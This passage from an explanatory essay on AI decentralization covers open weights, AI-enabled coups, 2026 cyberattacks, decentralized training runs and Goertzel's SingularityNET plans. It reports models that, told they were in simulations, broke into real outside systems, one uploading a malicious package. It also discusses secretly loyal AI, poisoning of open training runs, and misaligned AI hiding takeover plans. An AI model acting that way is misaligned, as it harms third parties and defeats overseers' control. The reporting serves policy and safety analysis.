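Some actors are also more dangerous than others. If 990 of the 1,000 would never cause a disaster and the other 10 each have a 10% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one disaster is about 65%. Keeping the AI from those 10 would remove the whole risk. That favours selective access over both a monopoly and publication, provided someone can identify the 10.

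The calculation also leaves out the risk that one of the few actors in control seizes permanent power. Suppose the chance of this is 1% a year with five actors and zero with a thousand. Without defences, five actors are still far safer, with a total annual risk of about 1.5% against 63% for a thousand. But if defences stop 99.5% of the other disasters, the total falls to about 1% with five actors and 0.5% with a thousand. The case for spreading AI to limit power therefore depends on very good defences against those other disasters.

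The post argues that concentrated power might be tolerable because advanced AI would make it so cheap to keep everybody comfortable that a few kind rulers could pay for it. Less kind rulers could not easily get rid of them, because each ruler could deter the others with weapons they could not stop, much as North Korea deters the United States with nuclear weapons.

One reader replied that powerful people also enjoy having power over others, and that North Korea makes this arrangement look bad because its citizens cannot threaten their rulers, even though those rulers can threaten foreigners. The reader argued that cheap weapons that favour attackers are good, because peasants gained political influence when firearms allowed them to kill knights.

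The reader was right about North Korea. But a gun can be aimed at one person, while an engineered disease could kill the rebels and their families as well as the ruler. Ordinary people could not sensibly use such a disease to defend their rights, and it would mostly serve people who do not care who dies.

### Rogue actors and disloyal insiders

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats advanced AI much as governments treat nuclear material. It calls on states to track AI chips, protect the weights of leading models from theft, and keep both away from terrorists and small hostile states. It counts open-weight models among the things that make misuse more likely.

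Hendrycks and colleagues also fear a monopoly. A state with the only superintelligence might be able to do as it liked with its rivals, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. They expect other states to threaten to sabotage any project that seems about to dominate, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

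This would preserve a balance among a few great powers, if each could tell how far the others' AI had advanced. It would do little to protect citizens whose own government misused AI. Sabotage is much harder once a model's weights are on thousands of private computers, so the strategy depends on AI staying in a few large data centres.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought were more worried about the owners of those data centres. Their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups describes how a head of state, general or company executive might take over a country. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse. AI workers and robot soldiers could replace them. An insider could also train an AI to be secretly loyal to that insider, and other people might then install it throughout the government and army. A small group could also keep the most capable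 systems for itself.

They recommend rules against using AI to seize power, independent checks for secret loyalties, and access to the best systems for several institutions that can restrain one another. This would decentralize AI much less than publishing the weights. A legislature, a court and a rival company could each have a capable AI without terrorists getting one. Under the earlier assumptions, 50 such institutions would have about a 5% chance of disaster a year, ten times the chance with five. But governments could choose and inspect these institutions, so each might be much less dangerous than a random member of the public.

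### Open models and cyberattacks in 2026

The time defenders have to prepare for a new danger depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Alexander, who had argued against OpenAI's openness in 2015, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that the gap was about six months and had been for several years. If so, when a company finds that its new model can do something dangerous, defenders have roughly half a year before anyone can download a model that can do it too.

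In June 2026 the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was speeding up cyberattacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious people. Mythos is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. If open models keep catching up, such a restriction can only be temporary, but a few months is enough to fix some important programs.

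In early November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that AI was helping people find and fix faults faster than ever. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting such faults, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

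Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* explained that attackers were using programs that let an AI carry out much of a break-in. Security teams had originally developed these programs to test their own defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to closed ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission.

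This is evidence that cheap open models help attackers, but it does not show how many attacks they caused. The NCSC did not separate attacks that used these models from attacks that used resold access, which withholding weights would not have prevented. It also found that the attackers exploited no new types of weakness, and CyberScoop reported the NCSC's view that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

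Supporters of open models can take some encouragement from that, because the necessary defences already exist and anyone can use them. But people had known about these defences for years without applying them everywhere. Attackers can now search for unprotected machines more easily, so careless organizations are more likely to be harmed.

Defenders also have trouble repairing faults as fast as AI finds them. By mid-November, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to the security firm VulnCheck. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of them, a share that had barely changed, so the number of exploited faults also roughly doubled. VulnCheck also examined a public list of faults that Anthropic's AI had found. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that the list showed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the people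 responsible for the software. Only about 4% of these faults were marked as fixed, though some of the reports were recent and the list may have been out of date.

The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September, argues that defenders "can't use AI in the same way attackers can". An attacker loses almost nothing if an AI fails a thousand times before it breaks in, but a hospital cannot let an AI shut down the wrong machine even once.

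Buterin could still be right that defenders will eventually win. He expected trouble while attackers had better tools for finding faults, and 2026 may be part of that period. But the period could get worse before it ends. In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* described a further leap. If open models remain six months behind, they will match it around mid-2027.

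They will also be harder to shut off. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a prototype virus that runs open-weight models on infected computers to work out how to infect more. Because the models run on those computers, no company can stop the virus by closing an account.

### Biological risks of open models

Researchers studying biological risks mostly have to rely on tests rather than records of attacks. They try to measure marginal risk, the extra harm that publishing a model makes possible compared with search engines and existing AI. For example, a model that explains how to grow a dangerous germ adds little risk if a library book explains it equally well. In a 2024 paper on the societal effects of open models, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found that most studies of misuse had not compared models with existing sources in this way.

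OpenAI made such a comparison in August 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models. Its researchers retrained the larger model, as an attacker might, to be as good as possible at tasks related to biological threats, and gave it access to the web. The retrained model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company did not consider highly dangerous, and only slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

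This test was more realistic than counting how often a finished model refuses, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. But OpenAI was judging its own release by its own standard of what was dangerous. The result also applies to a 2025 model, and other developers have since published stronger ones.

Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide a large cumulative change. If each release makes an attacker 10% more capable, ten releases make the attacker about 2.6 times as capable, even though no single release looked alarming. Developers therefore need a fixed limit as well as a comparison. EleutherAI's method of filtering training data may help a model stay below such a limit.

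### How well companies control closed models

The case for limiting powerful AI to a few organizations assumes that those organizations are fairly safe. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. METR, which tests advanced models, reviewed Anthropic's evidence that October. Its best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards.

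METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that METR saw but Anthropic left out of the public version made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. If models are safe mainly because they cannot do very much, they will become less safe as they become more capable.

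Closed models had already caused real break-ins. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation but had connected them to the internet by mistake. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic found that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, and an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face.

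These incidents make it hard to assume that five careful companies pose almost no danger. They do not show that a thousand less careful groups would be safer, because those groups could make the same mistake with an open model and might never notice or report it. Anthropic could investigate because it kept records of what its models did. It later suspended live internet access for all its internal tests, but nobody can make every owner of a downloaded model take either precaution.

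The incidents also weaken the objection that open weights would let hobbyists undermine a safety solution the large companies already have. If nobody can yet make a very capable AI reliably safe, the companies don't have such a solution.

### What would change each side's mind

In his 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander makes this point and no longer argues for withholding models. He explains that when he opposed OpenAI's original plan, he and others imagined AGI as a clever algorithm that anyone could run and improve once it leaked. Because training now takes so much computing power, people who download a model can use it but cannot easily build a better one. He is neutral about open weights, though he doubts they can last.

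He expects governments to act after the first serious harm. People hate making sacrifices to prevent a disaster, he argues, but readily accept strict measures after a small one. He expects AI to make terrorists twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so an attack that kills two people instead of one should come before one that kills millions. Governments would then ban open models. Campaigning for a ban now, he thinks, would use up political goodwill and probably fail.

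Alexander admits that there might be no small attack in time to serve as a warning, because such attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly. Going from twice as deadly to a thousand times as deadly takes about nine doublings, which would take three years at four months each. If terrorists attempted a biological attack once a year on average, the chance of three years without an attempt would be about 5%, compared with about 55% if they attempted one every five years. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more common as well as deadlier, and thinks hacking alone would get people's attention.

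A ban after the warning would also leave existing copies in circulation. This would matter less if those copies were no more dangerous than the model used in the attack. But governments might take months to identify AI as the cause, and developers could publish a more dangerous one in the meantime.

Alexander would be "shocked" if defenders with open models managed to avoid even a small disaster, but he thinks the benefits justify letting them try. His waiting strategy would be proved wrong if the first serious attack were so large that nobody could recover from it. The clearest evidence against the claim that good people with AI can stop bad people with AI would be rising losses among organizations that already follow good security practice, which the NCSC's November findings do not show. If open models reached the hacking ability of the best closed models of 2026 and serious attacks still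 did not increase over the next year or two, people who favour restrictions would have much less reason to fear cybercrime.

Buterin's optimism about computer security is harder to refute. He argues that if even a hundred million superintelligent AIs could not write secure code for critical systems, superintelligence would be much less powerful than people imagine. But attackers might get such AIs before defenders could use them to replace the old code.

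Misalignment is even harder to test by waiting, because a superintelligent AI that planned to take over would try not to give any warning. Alexander therefore excludes misalignment from his plan to wait for a small disaster. He still thinks open models add little to this danger while a trustworthy closed AI is six months ahead, because that AI could help people prepare. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead might be enough for the leading AI to defeat everyone else, which would be fatal if that AI were misaligned.

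## Training models across the internet, 2023 to 2026

Alexander became less worried about open weights because so few people can afford to train a leading model. Since 2023 several groups have tried to change that by training language models over the ordinary internet, on computers in many places that belong to different owners. If this works well enough, people outside the large companies could build new models together instead of waiting for a company to publish one.

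*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between two terms that people often confuse. A company that splits training among several of its own data centres is doing distributed training. Decentralized training uses computers contributed by a community, with no central body in charge. Nobody had fully achieved decentralized training by this strict definition in 2025, but several start-ups were aiming for it. Kryś and colleagues estimated that these start-ups had raised about $145 million.

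### Why developers normally train in one place

A language model learns by predicting the next word fragment in a huge amount of text. The chips process a batch of text, work out how to adjust the model's weights so that it would have predicted that batch slightly better, make the adjustment, and start on the next batch. To speed this up, developers give each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the batch. The copies have to combine their adjustments after every batch, or they would become different models.

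Chips in a data centre exchange data several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They can do this because the cables between them carry tens or hundreds of gigabytes a second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, thousands of times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 (671 billion parameters) over such connections would take 5,000 years if the machines exchanged everything after every step.

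Unreliable machines are another problem. Every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next, so one failure stops them all. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta could restart its own machines, but a volunteer may switch off a computer and never come back.

### How DiLoCo reduces the communication

In November 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a way to communicate much less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, short for "Distributed Low-Communication", described a method that works roughly like this:

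1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps, using its own share of the text.
3. Each site works out how much every weight has changed since the start.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. Every site applies the average to the starting copy, and all of them begin again from the result.

Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and each takes up 2 bytes. A full set of changes is then 20 gigabytes, which takes about 1,600 seconds to send at 100 megabits a second. If each training step takes 10 seconds, 500 steps take this long:

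| | Sending after every step | Sending after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent computing | 5,000 seconds | 5,000 seconds |
| Time spent sending | 800,000 seconds | 1,600 seconds |
| Total | About 9.3 days | About 1.8 hours |
| Share of time spent computing | 0.6% | 76% |

The sites can also compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest in each. Each change sent took 2 bits for its rough value and 12 bits for its position. A block therefore took 896 bits, about 1/146 of the 131,072 bits needed to send every change at full precision. Each site kept a record of what it had left out and added it to the next round's changes, so a small but persistent change would eventually be sent.

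In DeepMind's experiment, eight workers using DiLoCo did as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication. But Epoch AI, drawing on later experiments, estimates that going from one site to eight does as much damage as cutting the computing power by a factor of 1.5. If this loss of efficiency kept growing at the same rate, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing power as a single data centre to get the same result. Nobody has tried anything close to 10,000 sites, so this is only a rough guide.

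DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers once the model is large. The start-up Pluralis Research divides the model's layers among the machines instead. Each machine runs the text through its few layers and sends the result to the machine with the next layers. These results are large, so Pluralis designs the model so that machines can send about 100 times less data.

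*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), Pluralis's account of its system, argues that training across the internet should get easier with larger models. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data the machines send but quadruples the computing they do between transfers, so they spend less of their time waiting. A larger model may also need more machines in the chain, though, and each extra machine adds a delay.

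### The main runs

Four groups have trained the best-known models of this kind from scratch:

| Model | Group | Date | Parameters | Participants | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 sites at once, with 112 chips | Approved participants only |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion | Not given in the comparison by Lidin and colleagues | Approved participants only |
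| Covenant-72B | Templar, on the Bittensor network | Reported March 2026 | 72 billion | At least 70 in all, up to 20 counted in each round | Open |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 14 May to 23 June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 330 contributed machines in all, about 60 at once | Open, with a queue |

Bittensor is a blockchain network that rewards people with digital tokens for contributing to AI work. Templar, a project of the company Covenant AI, used the network to coordinate and pay the people who trained Covenant-72B.

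Results improved a great deal in little more than a year. Lidin and colleagues gave several models the same wide-ranging multiple-choice test, with four options per question. INTELLECT-1 got 33% right, and an early version of Consilience got 24%, about the same as guessing. Covenant-72B got 67%, slightly more than Llama 2, a model of similar size that Meta had trained in the usual way on nearly twice as much text. But Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, almost three years before Covenant-72B. Differences in the training text could account for part of the improvement.

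Anyone could apply to join the two open runs, but few people could have taken part. Templar expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are among the most expensive data centre chips. Pluralis accepted gaming graphics cards if the machine also had 80 gigabytes of RAM and a fast connection. It admitted no more than about 60 outside machines at a time, and only 208 of the 612 applicants it counted got in.

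Training in Pluralis's run continued at a steady speed, apart from two brief drops, even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of computing power, the system processed 63% as much text as a conventional cluster would have. The model also learned almost as well as one that Pluralis trained in a data centre for comparison. The run was still small, since all the machines together, including Pluralis's own, had about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 chips, going by the manufacturers' specifications.

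Prime Intellect divided the work differently when it trained INTELLECT-2 in 2025. After a model's initial training, developers often have it attempt many problems and then reinforce whatever led to the best answers. Producing the attempts takes most of the computing, and machines can do it separately with a slightly outdated copy of the model. More than 800 machines contributed. Training started from QwQ-32B, a model the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained, so the volunteers depended on a large company, as the hobbyists on r/LocalLLaMA did. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, although the decentralized method may not have been the reason.

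Prime Intellect trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes one of the company's more recent projects, a coding agent that people had downloaded more than 300,000 times by October. The company had used a swarm of over 2,000 agents to rewrite the coding agent's code.

### How far these runs are behind

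Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized models had been trained with about one-thousandth of the computing used for leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. It also found that the computing used by the largest decentralized projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both rates continued, the decentralized projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thought this unlikely before 2030, mainly because gathering enough machines would be difficult.

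Growth in the computation used to train models across the internet may already have slowed. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each word fragment. By this estimate, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 some 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, which would match the leading companies' growth but not close the gap. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and the most recent run, Pluralis-8B, took only about half as many operations as INTELLECT-1.

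Past projects suggest how much more computing power volunteers could contribute. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, once had more computing power than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Epoch AI calculates that an AI network with the same power could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion worth of equipment. Its machines cannot train AI, but the same money would pay for a data centre able to train a leading model. People bought that equipment to earn money, so an AI network on this scale would probably have to pay its participants well.

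Large companies can use the new methods too. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. One company could control all the sites, and it would not have to find that much electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to adopt any improvement that helps them, and so to stay ahead. A method that lets volunteers pool their computers may therefore help the companies those volunteers hope to compete with just as much.

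### Shared ownership and public records

Alexander Long, who founded Pluralis, has made the most direct case that training models this way is safer. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) argues that it reduces the risks of advanced AI because the training is transparent, many people govern it, and many have access to the result. He contrasts this with the present choice between a company's private service and weights that a company decides to publish.

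The published runs best support the claim about transparency. During the Pluralis-8B run, a public dashboard showed how well the model was learning, how it scored on standard tests and where the machines were. If a company trained a model in secret, outsiders might not know it existed. But people could not tell from a dashboard like this whether a very capable model was misaligned.

Developers can also keep public records without letting strangers take part. In September 2026, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), from the non-profit Open Athena, announced a run that anyone could watch live. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang, and his wife, Lori, donated the computing power. The Marin team publishes its code, experiments and training logs, and it predicted the model's final score in advance. Only 23 billion of the model's parameters are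 active at a time, but by the six-operations estimate the planned run would still take about five times as much computing as Covenant-72B.

These runs decentralized computing much more than decision-making. Contributors to Pluralis-8B supplied computing power, but Pluralis chose the model's design and its training text. Leaving aside the question of who controls the Bittensor network, Covenant AI's staff changed the training settings during their run when progress slowed. The runs also did not achieve the third sense of decentralization, many AIs that could check one another, because the hundreds of machines used for Pluralis-8B produced a single model with one set of flaws.

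### Models that no participant holds whole

Throughout Templar's run, every participant had a complete, up-to-date copy of Covenant-72B. This leaves little room for safety tests before release, because anyone who joins an open run of this type has the model before the testers have finished. If the model turned out to be dangerous, the group could decline to publish it, but the participants could keep their copies.

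Pluralis's system avoids this because each contributor receives only one section of the model. The company is also developing a method meant to prevent anyone from extracting the complete weights later. Its main reason is economic. If nobody can copy the model, people have to pay the network to use it, and the contributors can share the income. The same method would also prevent criminals from copying the model and retraining it to remove its safeguards.

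It would also prevent much of the research that EleutherAI wanted to make possible. Users could not fork the model if it behaved badly. The public would depend on the network's rules much as people now depend on a company's.

Pluralis-8B only partly put the idea into practice. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized" and that it required Pluralis's own machines. Only Pluralis's machines held the first and last sections, which contained 12 of the model's 32 layers, and Pluralis also had machines in each of the five sections between them. Pluralis could therefore have put the whole model together, which no outside contributor could have done alone.

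Neither of the 2026 reports gives evidence of safety testing. Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, but published it without reporting any test of whether it would help someone do serious harm. Pluralis's description of Pluralis-8B lists its design and training settings but no safety tests. It is unclear whether Prime Intellect and Nous Research ran such tests on their models, or whether any of the four groups has a policy for responding if a model became dangerous.

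This probably did little harm, because the models are much weaker than others that people can already download. It would matter more if models from decentralized runs caught up. A project with no owner may have nobody responsible for running tests, whereas a company that skips them can at least be blamed.

### How a dishonest participant could spoil a run

Anyone who joins an open run can also try to damage it. They might send random changes, or changes so large that they outweigh everyone else's. Someone who wants only the tokens might copy another participant's work. A more patient attacker might train on misleading text so that the finished model gives false answers on some subject.

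Templar used a program called a validator to guard against this. It applied each participant's changes to the model and measured whether the model then predicted a small sample of text better. Participants received different text to train on, so the validator could also look for copying. It gave a negative score to anyone whose changes helped more with random text than with their assigned text. The system also scaled down unusually large changes so that no single participant could dominate the average. About 24 participants submitted changes in a typical round, and the system used changes from about 17 of them.

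Pluralis relied more on controlling which machines could join. A central service checked that each machine was running an unmodified copy of Pluralis's software, then gave it a signed pass that other machines could verify. Only Pluralis's own machines did the averaging.

These checks should catch most people who are careless, lazy or openly destructive. A patient attacker is harder to stop, because changes that improve the model's general predictions could also teach it something harmful. EleutherAI's method of leaving dangerous biology out of the training text would be less reliable in an open run, since a participant could secretly put some back in. Both systems needed a person or company to run the checks, which gave them some of the central control the groups want to avoid.

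### Whether governments could find or stop such a run

Many proposals for regulating AI assume that training a powerful model takes a large data centre, which officials can find and inspect. Kryś and colleagues describe several ways the new methods weaken this assumption. A developer could avoid a rule by dividing the work among several cloud companies so that each part stayed below the reporting threshold. The companies might notice the parts communicating, but not easily, since the sites that trained INTELLECT-1 exchanged data only about once every 38 minutes. Buterin's emergency limit on computing has a similar gap because it exempts home computers. Most of the machines that outsiders contributed to Pluralis-8B had consumer graphics cards.

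It might also be impossible to switch such a run off. If it is spread across thousands of machines in many countries and can continue without any one of them, there is nobody a government can order to stop it. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem", and Kryś and colleagues found no clear solution to it. The problem also applies to using a trained model. They note that serving an open-weight model to many people still takes expensive machines, usually in data centres that a government can reach. Serving it from a network of home computers could remove that point of control too.

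All of the runs so far could have been stopped. Pluralis could have shut down its own machines or refused to renew the other machines' passes. Participants in Templar's run exchanged their changes through the storage service of one American company, Cloudflare, which could have closed their accounts. But Pluralis eventually wants to eliminate central coordination, so later systems may lack these weak points.

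*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to enforce AI rules through chips, warns that within a decade officials could lose the ability to detect leading training runs if distributed training methods keep improving. It also cites Mueller, a critic who considers AI computing "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. Goertzel similarly claims that no hardware chokepoint will exist.

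That goes well beyond what has happened so far. DiLoCo reduces the communication between chips but not the number of chips that a powerful model needs, so Kryś and colleagues expect export restrictions on advanced chips to remain useful. Current decentralized runs are also too small to fall under most of the proposed rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 20 times as many as Covenant-72B took. That threshold is the same whether a model is trained in a single building or across the internet.

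A network the size of Folding@home could pass that threshold in a couple of months. Epoch AI concludes that governments cannot reliably use data centres to control models small enough for such a network to train. Better methods and chips will gradually let people do more with the same number of machines, so rules based on large data centres can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but probably cannot prevent it permanently.

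## SingularityNET and the argument for a network that cannot be copied, 2017 to 2026

Goertzel wants to prevent copying for safety, whereas Pluralis wants to stop people from copying its models mainly so that contributors can earn money from them. Since OpenCog, critics had told Goertzel that anyone could fork an open-source AGI and remove its good intentions. In 2026 he responded with a plan for a network whose code would be open but whose most dangerous abilities would work only while many separate computers cooperated.

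### From a token sale to an alliance

Goertzel leads SingularityNET, which sold its first digital tokens in 2017. AI programs were meant to offer services to people and to one another, and use the tokens to pay. In 2026 he told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that hardly anyone had taken this "inter-agent economy" seriously at the time. He also wanted a place to run AGI, once somebody built it, "without any central owner or controller".

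Goertzel's intended AGI is OpenCog Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog. It combines neural networks with parts that work on explicit statements. One part, the Atomspace, stores facts and the links between them. Another, Probabilistic Logic Networks, draws uncertain conclusions from those facts, and a third writes small programs, tests them and keeps the best. Programmers write Hyperon in MeTTa, a language in which a program can easily rewrite itself. They also use MeTTa to write programs for ASI:Chain, a blockchain Goertzel's team is developing to run Hyperon on many people's machines.

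In March 2024 SingularityNET agreed to merge its token with those of Fetch.ai, which makes software agents, and Ocean Protocol, which runs a data marketplace. The announcement, *Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Superintelligence Alliance*, promised "one universal decentralized AI token". Goertzel later joked to Shapira that "building a token called ASI is easier than building the actual ASI". *Is Three a Crowd?* (2024), by the law firm Mayer Brown, described the alliance as possibly the largest decentralized joint venture ever proposed. Its governing body included Goertzel as chief executive and two of Ocean's founders, Trent McConaghy and Bruce Pon.

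Ocean left the Alliance on 9 October 2025. According to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*, Ocean wanted independent control of its token's economics. *Beyond the Token Merger* (Hayes, 2026), from a site that seems to use AI reporters, adds that Ocean accused Fetch.ai of pressing it to convert tokens that belonged to a third party. Ocean also complained that the Alliance was slow and cared more about show than products. The other two members disputed this account.

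The ASI Alliance released early versions of ASI:Chain and Hyperon for developers on 13 November 2025. Hayes reported that the chain was still at that stage in July 2026, and Goertzel expected a full launch around the end of the year. He is also setting up OpenBGI, a business paired with a non-profit, and told Shapira that OpenAI should have been organized this way. He wants contracts between the two halves to stop the business from sidelining the non-profit once they have an AGI.

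### The reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Goertzel replied on 1 October in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He agreed that nobody could rule out extinction but objected, as he had in his 2010 post on the "Scary Idea", to concluding that it was nearly certain.

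He thought Yudkowsky and Soares treated intelligence as pure optimization and ignored the experiences and relationships that shape real minds. In his view, a mind able to improve itself into a superintelligence would tend to become more complex and adaptable, making it unlikely to pursue one narrow goal. He pointed out that mammals are generally more intelligent and compassionate than reptiles, and that people extend compassion more widely than most other mammals. Training influences how language models behave, which he took as a hint that people can teach values to an AI.

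The comparison with mammals is weak evidence. Mammals need to care for their young, and their warmth could have evolved for that reason rather than as a result of intelligence. Octopuses are clever too, but most live alone and some eat one another. The evidence from language models is better because it concerns AI. It shows that training changes behaviour, but not that the change would last in a system powerful enough to ignore its trainers.

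Goertzel also argued that AGI would be "technically safer" if thousands or millions of people helped to develop and govern it, because it would be less likely to have the narrow goals of one company or army. He compared this to open-source programs, which are often safer than closed ones. This is a good argument about goals that people choose, but it is much weaker for goals that an AI might pick up by accident during training, however many people had voted on what to teach it.

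A reader of the post noted that the book condemns only "anything remotely like current technologies" and does not call beneficial AGI impossible, as Goertzel had said it did. Hyperon might therefore escape the book's argument if it worked without such technologies, but so far it still partly relies on them. OmegaClaw, an agent that Goertzel's team built in MeTTa after seeing OpenClaw, gets much of its ability from ordinary language models.

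He was more worried about the years before superintelligence. Automation might destroy jobs faster than new ones appeared, and poor countries could not afford to support everyone who lost work. He feared this would lead to terrorism and fascist crackdowns, and thought an AGI developing in such a world would be more likely to turn out badly. He also feared that frightening people about AGI would drive its development into secrecy or leave a small elite in charge.

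Goertzel told Shapira the next year that he had worked out a mathematical argument that a compassionate, well-designed superintelligence would probably keep its values as it changed itself, because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He conceded that he had not managed to prove the same for an AGI only about as capable as a person, and that he was not convinced an AI with nasty values would become kind. His argument is therefore weakest for the period he considers most dangerous, between human-level AGI and superintelligence.

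### A lower target than full agreement

Goertzel's 2026 essay "Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1" responded to proposals by Anthropic and OpenAI on AI that helps improve AI. Anthropic wanted countries and companies to prepare a way to slow down or pause together. OpenAI wanted the United States to stay ahead and make sure defensive abilities grew faster than offensive ones. Goertzel thought each company had mistaken a single approach for a complete solution.

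Goertzel began by distinguishing two meanings of "alignment". In the "warm" sense, an AI shares people's goals. In the "cold" sense, it may have alien interests but never does anything horrible to people. He calls the second "acatastrophe" and considers it enough for survival. For an age of plenty, an AI would also need some disposition to help, but it would not have to share human tastes or ultimate purposes. By contrast, he regards the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's hope of giving superintelligence maternal instincts as the hardest version of the problem.

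The distinction is useful because people who disagree about the good life can still agree on avoiding extinction. But the lower goal may not be much easier to achieve. If Omohundro is right, an AI with alien interests has a reason to take the land and energy that people live on. It will reliably leave people alone only if it cares about their survival or is unable to harm them. Goertzel relies heavily on the network's design to make it unable to harm them.

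He wrote that his claim was "certainly not that decentralization is automatically safe". In his view it prevents some failures and invites others, and the balance depends on seven conditions, which he calls "hinges":

| Condition | The question | Goertzel's claim for Hyperon | The support he offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does AGI need giant data centres that governments can watch? | No, it can run on scattered, ordinary machines | Its learning methods rely more on information close at hand, so machines can work further apart |
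| Observability | Can people see what the AI is doing? | Yes, better than in a company's closed laboratory | People can read its logical steps and search its store of knowledge |
| Takeoff | Will it improve gradually or suddenly? | Nobody knows, but people could follow the changes | It improves by testing programs and revising beliefs, one step at a time |
| Forkability | Can someone run a copy alone? | A copy would lose much of what made the original powerful | The shared knowledge, reputations and cooperating agents stay with the network |
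| Lead-scaling | Does the whole network stay ahead of a breakaway copy? | Yes, and its lead should grow | More participants should give it a richer picture of the world |
| Offence–defence | Does an early advantage help attackers or defenders? | A varied, open network defends best, but engineered diseases remain a severe problem | Many independent people can look for threats and share repairs |
| Stewardship | Are those in charge well-meaning and competent? | A network reflects its participants' interests better than a company or state would | Planned limits on power, and votes weighted by reputation |

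Goertzel supports the argument almost entirely by describing the design. He asked language models to turn the argument into mathematics, but doubted that the result added much for human readers. He has not yet measured any of the seven on a working network of the kind he describes.

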